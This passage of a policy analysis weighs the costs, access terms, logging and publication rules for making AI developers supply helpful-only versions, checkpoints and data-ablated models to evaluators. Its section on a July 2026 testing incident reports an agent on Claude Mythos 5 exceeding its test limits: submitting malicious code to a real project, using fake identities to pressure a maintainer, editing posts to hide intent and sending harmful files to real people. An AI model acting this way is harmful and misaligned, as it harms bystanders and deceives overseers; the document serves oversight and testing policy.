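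The true cost could fall outside this range. The seven-figure computing budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study is similar, but it was for a much smaller model and also covered extra training in dangerous subjects. Repeating all of post-training without the refusals would cost far more: about $77 million at the same efficiency, if post-training took 10% of the operations.

If the version already exists, the developer only has to run it for the evaluators. A model of this size should fit on 16 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median listed price of $7.99 an hour for a B200 in November 2026, so running one copy for four weeks would cost about $86,000. Evaluators may need several copies to finish their tests in that time, but even ten would cost less than $1 million.

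### Training a model without selected data

The chip-hours in a training run equal its total operations divided by the useful operations each chip performs in an hour. As a simple estimate, if each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million.

Both assumptions are optimistic for 2026. The estimate assumes that the chips reach 40% of the H100's peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, which has the same peak speed but moves data more slowly, so 35% is a reasonable central assumption for the H100. The $2 price is below both the $2.74 for completed rentals and the $3.26 median listed price that Sarı gives for reserved H100s.

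| Case | Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Full run | Proxy with 1% of the operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 40% | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million | $1.4 million |
| Central | 35% | $2.74 | 80 million | $220 million | $2.2 million |
| Pessimistic | 15% | $3.26 | 187 million | $610 million | $6.1 million |

A useful comparison needs more than one proxy model. Suppose the developer trains proxies at three sizes, using 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the full run's operations. If it trains each size with and without the data, using three random seeds each time, it needs 18 models. Together they use about 6.7% as many operations as the full run and cost about $15 million in the central case.

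Much cheaper experiments can still be informative. Training one of the small models that Tice and colleagues used to study text about AI would cost about $55,000 today. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach a small model the biology filtered out of its training data, and each attempt would cost about $160 at Sarı's median price for the H200.

The research group Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. Repeating it in full would cost about $1.1 billion in the central case. Newer models may have used more operations, but developers often don't disclose the figure.

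A leading company could afford to do this occasionally. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2025 was about $9 billion, so the central estimate of $220 million is about 2.4% of that. Requiring a rerun for every model would be a much heavier burden. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of research and development computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its smaller rival MiniMax. Repeating all of those runs would raise each company's spending by about the same percentage. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain, because about 40% of the estimated training cost came from one video model.

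### Delay and scarce chips

Rental prices understate the cost of a rerun when chips are scarce. To repeat the example run in 100 days, a developer would need about 33,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported in the spring that on-demand chips of every type had sold out, and that it was hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s. A developer repeating a run then would probably have taken the chips from its customers or its own researchers. More recently, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some companies have chips to spare. A regulator that doesn't need the result before release can reduce the cost by letting the developer wait until chips are less scarce.

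If the result has to come before release, a four-week delay could easily cost more than making a helpful-only version. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in the spring, or about $1.9 billion every four weeks. If the delay cost a company of that size 5% of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose $96 million. The 5% is only an assumption, and the loss to the public would be smaller because some customers would use a competitor's model.

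Regulators can avoid most of this delay by telling developers early which versions to supply. Developers can then make the helpful-only version while they finish the released model, so evaluators can test both at the same time.

### What developers already fund

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have already promised to cover some of the evaluators' costs. Appendix 3.4, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires enough computing power for long tests, parallel tests and repeats. It also requires engineering help, such as finding software faults or refusals that may have lowered a score, and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Appendix 3.5 extends these resources to external evaluators but doesn't mention their fees.

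Industry objected to a similar provision in the Code's second draft. A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argued that giving evaluators time, engineering support, compute budgets and "non-restrictive" access would "go far beyond the still-evolving norms" of the industry. It argued instead for a choice of post-release methods, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report faults). It also warned that other parts of the draft would divert safety staff to paperwork.

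The concern about staff is reasonable, because the engineers who prepare a helpful-only version for outsiders might otherwise be testing the model. But the proposed alternatives couldn't replace testing before release, and people looking for bugs in the released model would still face its refusals. The cost of computing is a weak objection for a large company, which could run ten copies of the example model for four weeks for less than $1 million. The final Code kept the computing budgets and requires "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive" access for evaluators.

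### Who should pay for what

The developer should normally pay to make, keep and run the versions, because it decides how dangerous a model to build and only it knows how to make them cheaply. It may try to save money by making a poor version, so evaluators need to check that the helpful-only version is as capable as the released one. Developers may also find it hard to pass the cost on to customers. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a price war and cheaper open-source models have pushed down what users pay for AI this year, while chip rental prices have risen.

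A developer should not hire and pay its own evaluator, though, or the evaluator will face the same pressure as the laboratory that tested Bolar's drugs. The regulator should choose the evaluator and pay it from a fund whose payments don't depend on the result.

A levy on large developers would be the best source for that fund. At 1% of the computing cost of each final training run, it would raise $2.2 million from the example model. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. If each paid the levy at today's prices, the total would be at least $66 million, enough for about four sets of proxy experiments. The fund would still depend heavily on a few companies, so the law should set the rate for several years at a time and add some public money, as drug regulation does.

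Public funding gives evaluators the most independence from industry, but it makes them depend on annual budgets and makes taxpayers cover a cost that profitable companies create. It suits the regulator's own staff and purchases of ordinary access to released models, much as the US road safety agency buys the cars it tests. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter thought that the European Commission's AI safety unit needed 100 staff, and that low pay and slow hiring would send the best candidates elsewhere. Even the full set of versions in the example would be of little use if the regulator had nobody able to test them.

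Developers could also share the cost of proxy experiments. If ten companies split the $15 million study, each would pay $1.5 million. The Code already encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. But each company would prefer to let the others pay and then read the results, so the levy should fund experiments that answer general questions, such as whether filtering out virology papers works better in larger models. A shared experiment can't show whether one developer's filter works on its own data, so a developer that relies on its filter to justify weaker safeguards elsewhere should pay for that test itself.

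Making evaluators pay for the versions they request would discourage unnecessary requests. But a nonprofit or university could rarely spend several million dollars on a helpful-only version, so only governments and rich companies would decide what to test. The developer might also exaggerate its costs, and there is no list price to check them against. This method works best when the regulator is the one requesting the version. For a full-size data-ablated model, the regulator should pay a substantial share from the levy fund, because spending its own budget gives it a reason to try cheaper tests first.

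### Smaller and open-weight developers

Some costs fall more heavily on smaller developers. Storage and training cost less for a smaller model, but a company needs security staff and people who know how to remove refusals for a model of any size. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", comply in simpler ways. These companies can also ask the AI Office for support or resources to arrange external evaluation.

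Spending on training is a better basis for the levy than the number of employees, because a company with few employees isn't necessarily short of money. Such a company must have spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model like the one in the example. A percentage levy also avoids the problem with a flat fee, which would take a larger share of a small company's budget.

The regulator also needs to update the training compute threshold at which a duty begins. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2030, and the Code's drafters warned that hundreds could soon exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. If the threshold never changed, a duty meant for the most advanced models would gradually spread to developers whose models were years behind.

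Developers that publish a model's weights may earn nothing when other companies run it, which makes it harder to recover the cost of testing. But that isn't a good reason to exempt a highly capable model from testing before release, because the developer can't withdraw the weights later. A regulator can help by paying an evaluator to make the helpful-only version from the nearly finished model. A developer with little revenue should pay a lower levy, but large companies such as Meta and Google should pay the normal rate even when they give a model away.

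Any relief for small developers should reduce what they pay without making the test easier to pass, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether it comes from a large company or a small one.

### When a test is worth its price

A regulator should require a version only if at least one plausible result would change a decision, such as whether to allow release, which safeguards to require or who may use the model. It should also compare the cost with the likely benefit. A test is worth its price if

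C < p × L

where C is the full cost, including delay and the risk of theft, p is the chance that the result leads to a better decision, and L is the expected harm that the better decision would prevent.

Suppose that releasing a model with its current safeguards carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that stronger safeguards would remove this risk. L, the expected damage they would prevent, is then $1 billion. Counting only the direct costs, a $5 million helpful-only version is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of leading the regulator to require those safeguards. The threshold is 1.5% for the $15 million set of proxy models and 22% for the $220 million rerun. If L were ten times larger, the threshold for the rerun would be only 2.2%, so the result depends heavily on L, which nobody can estimate precisely.

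The regulator also has to estimate p in light of what cheaper tests have already shown. For example, a rerun is unlikely to change the decision if evaluators have already got dangerous help from the released model. A helpful-only version can also add little if the developer already uses its strictest safeguards. Testing it would still be worthwhile if a very high score would stop the release, or if the developer wanted permission to relax the safeguards.

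For old checkpoints, p is the chance that someone will later need them to investigate a problem and will make a better decision as a result. If keeping them costs $1.6 million and $1 billion is at stake, p needs to be only 0.16% to justify the expense, or about 0.8% if keeping them also requires the $6 million of extra security staff. This supports keeping a limited set even though nobody yet knows which test they will be useful for.

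An official who can't estimate L can still write down, before requesting a version, what the regulator would do after a high, low or unclear result. If the regulator would do the same thing in every case, it should not request the version. If its actions would differ, it should choose the cheapest version that could distinguish between those results, and give the developer its reasons.

A spending limit would help prevent excessive requests, but the law should set it as a share of the model's training cost rather than in dollars, because GPU prices change. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page shows its H100 price index falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. At the 2023 price, the central estimate for a full rerun would have been $531 million instead of $220 million. A limit of 10% of the cost of the final training run would allow either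 the helpful-only version or the set of proxy models in the example. To exceed the limit, the regulator should have to show that cheaper tests have failed to settle a decision and that the more expensive test probably would.

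## Giving testers access without leaking the model or its secrets

Outside testers can examine most special versions of a model over a remote connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This protects the developer's secrets fairly well, but it does less to protect the public from a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. It also lets the developer see the testers' questions. A regulator that requires developers to share these versions should therefore set terms for how testers access the model, what the model can connect to during a test, who keeps the records and who may publish the results.

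### What each side needs to protect

The developer needs to protect the weights and the methods behind them, such as the training data and the model's design. A competitor that learns the methods can build a similar model more cheaply.

The public needs protection from the helpful-only version, which would help anyone who managed to log in. If testers let a model use tools, it can also cause harm nobody asked for.

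Evaluators need to protect their test questions. A developer that saw them could train its next model to fail or refuse exactly those questions. It could also do this by accident if records of the test ended up in its training data. Some questions about weapons are also classified or dangerous in themselves.

Developers' interest in detecting theft conflicts with testers' interest in keeping their questions private. The surest way for a developer to catch someone stealing the model is to record everything testers do, but that record would contain all of their questions.

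### How much access testers get

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At each higher level, testers also get more information about the model.

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts to the model, its checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read the model's reasoning; turn classifiers on and off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
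| 2 | Also fine-tune the model without filters, change how it chooses words and see log probabilities | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also read and change the model's internal calculations | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

They think the EU's Code of Practice requires at least level 1 access for at least 20 business days, though they accept that others may interpret the Code differently. In January 2026, they thought leading companies could already offer level 2, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried level 3 on a model whose weights were not public.

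Helpful-only versions and checkpoints are in level 1 because the levels measure how deeply a tester can look into a model. The depth of access largely determines the risk to the developer's secrets, but not the risk to the public. A tester with level 3 access to an ordinary checkpoint could learn more about how the developer builds its models, but a tester with level 1 access to a helpful-only version could ask it for help with an attack. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that the lowest level needs the least security.

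In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the security risks of each type of access. They work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project. The table gives some of their ratings. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and a dash means they gave no rating.

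| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Real-world harm | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
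| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They cover private evaluators testing closed models, not government regulators, and there is no separate rating for helpful-only versions. A medium rating for real-world harm from sending prompts is reasonable when the model can refuse. A helpful-only version comes with its safeguards already removed, so the high rating for changing a model's internals is a better guide.

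### Testing through a remote interface

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on its own servers and evaluators send it prompts through an API. This suits helpful-only versions and most checkpoints, and it is enough for question sets, red teaming and long tasks in which the evaluator supplies the tools. Evaluators who can also fine-tune the model through the API can check whether a helpful-only version has an ability that prompting alone doesn't reveal.

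The most serious risk is a stolen login. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. Someone who stole a token for a helpful-only version could use the model without access to its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by giving access only to named people with physical security keys and by making every account expire automatically when the test ends.

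An evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's login, could also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Developers usually look for this by watching for unusually heavy use, but thorough safety tests also involve heavy use. Log probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, as researchers have shown with a commercial model. But they also let evaluators get precise results from fewer attempts, and Charnock and colleagues suggest providing them to partly make up for a short testing period.

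A remote interface gives the evaluator the least protection, because the developer's computers receive every question and, without the checks described earlier, the evaluator can't tell which model is answering.

### Working on the developer's premises

Some tests need more access than a remote interface can safely offer. To judge a data-ablated model, for example, an evaluator may have to search the training data for material the filter missed. Access to training data has a high risk rating for both accidental leaks and copying of methods, so the evaluator should search it on the developer's machines and take away only the findings. The same arrangement suits tests that examine the model's internal calculations. It also suits experiments that restart training from a checkpoint, which need the developer's computing cluster.

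Other industries already manage visits like these with staff screening, escorts, rooms for reading documents and temporary accounts. None of this stops people from remembering what they saw. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Evaluators who can change a model's weights could also damage the model or hide something in it, so they should work on a copy that never goes back into the product.

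The arrangement also makes evaluators depend on the developer. They use its computers, ask its engineers for help and bring their test questions into its building. This makes it a poor choice when the regulator suspects the developer is hiding something, unless evaluators can bring their own equipment.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

Attestation relies on a secure enclave, a type of protected area. Of the four arrangements, only the enclave is designed to keep both the weights and the questions secret.

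An enclave works best for a fixed set of questions with an automatic score. If only the score leaves the enclave, evaluators can test a helpful-only version on dangerous biology without anyone reading its answers. Red teaming is harder, because the experts have to read each answer before deciding what to ask next. Letting them read the answers inside the enclave still protects the weights, but a dishonest evaluator could collect dangerous instructions.

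Like attestation, enclaves are not yet practical for the largest models, and they are not yet secure against the machine's owner. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Using enclaves for proxy models is more realistic for now, because many proxies are small enough to run on a single protected chip. A developer could let evaluators compare filtered and unfiltered proxies without showing them either model's weights.

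### Sending the weights to a government facility

If the developer sends a copy of the weights to a secure government facility, testers there can do almost anything with it, including fine-tuning it and examining its internals. The developer also can't see what they ask. This arrangement suits a helpful-only version when the questions are classified, or when the regulator has good reason to think the developer might interfere with the test.

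A leak of the weights would be permanent. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A government facility should be far more secure, but it might hold helpful-only versions from several companies, which would make it one of the most valuable targets in the field.

The facility would also need suitable chips, the developer's software and engineers who know how to run the model. If they set the model up badly, it will score too low, and the developer won't be there to notice. EU law lets the European Commission request access to weights, but doesn't specify whether the Commission can take a copy away.

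For most tests, regulators should start with the remote interface and choose another arrangement only if the evaluator can explain why the interface isn't enough. Working on the developer's premises is justified for examining training data and the model's internals, but weights should rarely be transferred.

### The incident of July 2026

These arrangements are mainly designed to stop people from stealing or misusing the model. The UK's AISI had a different problem in the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, when a model it was testing acted against people who weren't involved in the test.

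AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on simulated computer networks, where each model had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers, both of which were common practice at the time.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people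 to try to get them to run harmful code. In another case, an agent left public notes for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did not do so in any of their combined 44 runs.

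This happened partly because AISI had set up some runs wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. But the agent also broke the limits in some runs where it had the right instructions. AISI had thought that a model with alignment training wouldn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so nobody had given the agent that instruction.

AISI had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, so the model did not break out of a sealed environment. Only its outside filters were off. It still had its refusal training, so it was not a helpful-only version. A helpful-only version needs at least as much containment, because the developer has also removed the refusal training that might stop it.

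The model's own judgement is not a reliable safeguard. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

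Readers of the RUSI ratings would have had no warning of this. Hurel and colleagues concentrated on people who exploit access and on accidental leaks, and largely set aside models that misbehave on their own. They did not rate access to tools and network connections for real-world harm, and that was the type of access that mattered in July.

### Containing a less restricted version

AISI has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic had reached a similar view after its own incidents with a misconfigured test environment. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and decided it needed several.

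In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. The evaluator should check this before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable and tell the model what it may and may not do. During the test, an automatic monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should alert a person and end the run if the model exceeds its limits.

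The instructions to the model are the weakest of these layers, given how Mythos 5 reasoned in the replays, but they are still worth including because they take almost no effort to add and make it clear afterwards whether the model broke a rule.

A sealed environment makes some tests less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access. AISI staff must now justify internet access each time rather than allow it by default. After changing its internet access, monitoring and test design, AISI could resume most evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its highest-risk cybersecurity tests had been interrupted for about two months, which matters because AISI tries to test models before their release.

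Anthropic's practices cover only cybersecurity tests. A regulator should apply them whenever a less restricted version can use tools, since an agent ordering laboratory supplies could also affect people outside the test. If the model only answers questions, the evaluator needs less containment, but has to store the answers securely and delete them once nobody needs them.

### Should the developer keep logs?

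Developers normally record who uses a model, their prompts and the model's outputs. Under Article 2(3) of its July 2026 regulation, the European Commission can require a developer to disable logging of the Commission's access "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the logs would learn the Commission's questions and could probably work out what the Commission suspected.

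CCIA Europe, an industry association, had asked the Commission to delete this power from the draft. It argued that developers need logs to monitor security, and that switching them off conflicts with their duty under the AI Act to protect their models from attack. Switching off logs, it said, could also break rules enforced by data protection, cybersecurity or financial authorities. Instead, it suggested confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments that leave the logs on.

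Both sides have a good case. Without any logs, a developer couldn't tell whether someone with a stolen Commission login was copying its model. Stored records are also useful long after a test, as when Anthropic searched its transcripts for incidents. The AISI incident supports the industry's position less strongly, because AISI discovered it by monitoring its own network. The Commission's power applies only to the developer's logs, so evaluators can and should keep their own.

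To detect theft, a developer mostly needs to know who connected, when, from where and how much data moved, but the Commission mostly needs to hide the questions and answers. The developer could therefore keep the connection records, while an independent third party held an encrypted copy of the questions and answers. The third party would open it only in agreed circumstances, such as a suspected theft, a serious incident or a dispute over the results.

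The regulation doesn't mention this arrangement, but its wording could allow it. If a third party can keep the questions confidential, it is hard to argue that the developer must stop all logging.

This would meet most of both sides' concerns, but a sealed record read weeks later can't stop an attack in progress. The third party would also have to run an automatic monitor during the test and alert both sides without revealing the questions. Because the third party would hold many dangerous answers, it would need security close to the developer's.

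A third party can't stop a dishonest developer from reading the questions, either. The questions have to reach the developer's servers before the model can answer them, and the developer could secretly copy them there. Switching off the logs has the same weakness, because the Commission would have to trust that they were off. When the questions must stay secret even from a developer that breaks the rules, the test should run in an enclave or on machines the developer doesn't control.

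### Duties on the experts

When the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model, they must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them, and they must maintain those arrangements throughout the appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. CCIA Europe also wanted experts to delete everything when their contracts ended, but the article on experts doesn't require this, so an access agreement should.

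The Commission must also consider whether an expert is independent, including any shared ownership, staff or resources and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test a helpful-only version learned under agreements with the companies that make them. If the Commission disqualified everyone with such an agreement, it would lose much of the available expertise. The regulation only requires it to consider the contracts, so it can distinguish an evaluator that needs a developer's money from one that signed an agreement to get access.

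A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, so a developer can't easily remove a critic. CCIA Europe also complained that one expert could test models from several competing companies. Banning this would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent experts from comparing the models, and experts are scarce. A better rule would bar experts from working for a developer for a period after testing its competitors' models.

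### Who can publish the results

Private evaluators have no general right to publish what they find, so their contracts determine whether they can. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under terms that let Anthropic redact any of the review or veto it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic did neither, and that the reviewers made only small changes in response to the company's comments. The published review is quite critical. The reviewers had seen examples Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

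That is a good sign about this review, but a veto causes trouble even when nobody uses it. Readers never find out about reviews that developers block, so they can't tell whether the published ones are typical. Evaluators may also soften their conclusions to avoid a veto.

Public testers can face a milder form of the same pressure. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. AISI still published its account of the July incident, but that account also described AISI's own mistakes. A developer might be less forgiving of a report that criticised only its model.

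Developers have legitimate reasons to remove some details from a tester's report, such as how to get past a safeguard that they haven't fixed yet, or a model's instructions for making a pathogen. Contracts should list the kinds of detail a developer can remove, and shouldn't let it remove a conclusion for being embarrassing. The regulator should receive the full text, and the public version should show where the cuts are. If the developer needs time to fix a fault before publication, the contract should limit the delay, perhaps to 30 days, and allow none when people are in immediate danger.

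Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, and that contracts protect evaluators who do their research in good faith. Evaluators should inform the regulator at the same time, which PharmaKinetics failed to do when it first suspected Bolar.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two companies have recently gone further and let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

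OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement is probably better for finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator with broad access can follow a lead from one part of the company to another. The evaluator could also check whether the helpful-only version that other testers received was the best one available. But the arrangement relies heavily on six people from one organisation, who may come to see things as Anthropic does. METR could reduce that risk by replacing some of them regularly.

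Using four organisations gives OpenAI a wider range of methods and makes one evaluator's blind spot less likely to go unnoticed. But the evaluators could miss an important problem if it lies outside all of their agreed scopes. OpenAI's right to remove "confidential" information could also be broader than Anthropic's right to make narrow redactions, since a company can treat almost anything about an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI's use of that right will matter more than the agreement's wording.

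METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, but it has to keep each company's secrets from the other. Bank examiners face the same problem, though the law gives them access, while METR gets its access through contracts with the companies it examines.

Embedded evaluators can help check how a developer makes, stores and tests its special versions. They shouldn't replace testers who work elsewhere, because they see the model mainly through the developer's systems. A regulator could ask embedded evaluators to confirm that a helpful-only version is genuine and then have a different organisation test it remotely.

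### A checklist for an access agreement

Before a test begins, the regulator, the developer and the evaluator should agree on the following points in writing.

- Which version the evaluator will test, which checkpoint it came from, and its hash.
- What the test is meant to find out, and the lowest level of access that makes this possible.
- Where the model will run, and why a remote interface isn't enough if they choose something else.
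- The names of everyone with access, how they log in, and the date when their accounts expire automatically.
- How long the evaluator has, with at least 20 business days for a full evaluation, and which engineers will help if something breaks.
- What the model can connect to during the test. The answer should be nothing outside the test environment unless the evaluator has justified an exception.
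- Who monitors the model while it runs, and who can stop it. The developer and the evaluator should both be able to.
- Who holds the connection records and who holds the questions and answers, when anyone may open them, and when they must be deleted.
- A ban on the developer using the test questions for training or passing them on.
- How soon the evaluator must report a dangerous ability or a security breach to the developer and the regulator.
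- Which details the developer can remove from the published report, how long it can delay publication, and a statement that it has no veto.
- What the evaluator must return or delete afterwards, and who checks that it has done so.

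## Mandate, conditional duty or voluntary practice

A regulator can require special versions from every developer of highly capable models, require them only under certain conditions, or rely on developers to supply them voluntarily. The case for a general mandate has three premises: the versions provide evidence that the released model can't, developers won't reliably supply them voluntarily, and regulators can use them well. Each premise holds for some versions, developers and countries but not for others, so a conditional duty is usually the better choice.

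### Whether the versions add evidence

This premise is most convincing for helpful-only versions, especially when the released model refuses long tasks that testers can't rescore. It is weaker for old checkpoints, which are mostly useful after something has gone wrong. It is weakest for full-size data-ablated models, because cheaper tests usually provide enough evidence to decide.

The best reply is that some of the most serious risks depend less on the model than on how its developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, and that safety also depends on factors such as whether the company monitors every use of the model. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform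 for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar case. It recommends that evaluators work continuously inside companies and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

This reply is strong when the risk is that a model acts against its developer, but much weaker when the risk is misuse, which depends mainly on the model's abilities and safeguards. A regulator should therefore justify a mandate mainly by the risk of misuse, and should check the company's internal practices separately.

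### Whether developers will supply them unasked

Anthropic and OpenAI already make and share helpful-only versions of their models, although no law requires them to make any. The premise that developers won't make these versions unless required is more plausible for those that disclose less about their testing, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Voluntary access can also stop suddenly, even when the developer is willing. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

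Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. On 22 September, it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) called this the second blow to AISI that month. The interruption may have been short, since The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had reversed its request.

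These events show that voluntary testing is fragile, but they are weaker evidence for a mandate than they seem. The obstacle was a request from the companies' own government, which had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier. If British law had required access, the companies would have had to disobey one of the two governments. Parliament could have banned the models from the British market until AISI had tested them, but the companies might simply have delayed the British release. An agreement between the two governments would probably have helped AISI more.

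Companies also revise their own promises. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed in November but argued that they fall short of that pledge. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biology safeguards and support for California's SB 53.

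Amodei's list is evidence that companies sometimes act against their commercial interests. But a regulator needs to know that a company will also supply a special version of its next model for testing, and a company that can change its policy whenever it needs flexibility can't guarantee that.

A duty that covers only existing versions could make this problem worse, since a developer could avoid it by never making a helpful-only version. No developer is yet known to have done this, but a decision not to make something is hard to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI still make helpful-only versions more than a year after the EU published its Code of Practice, which covers such a version only "if it exists". That is weak evidence against the worry, because both companies need the versions for their own tests. A developer that does little testing has a stronger incentive to avoid the duty.

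### Whether regulators can use them well

This premise is most doubtful in the United States. The Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

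The centre's independence is also uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials will answer to two White House officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office made the September request about British testing. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties might bring the centre more influence and money.

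The government's voluntary framework for testing cyber capabilities has a similar weakness. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, so they could start sooner than a new agency.

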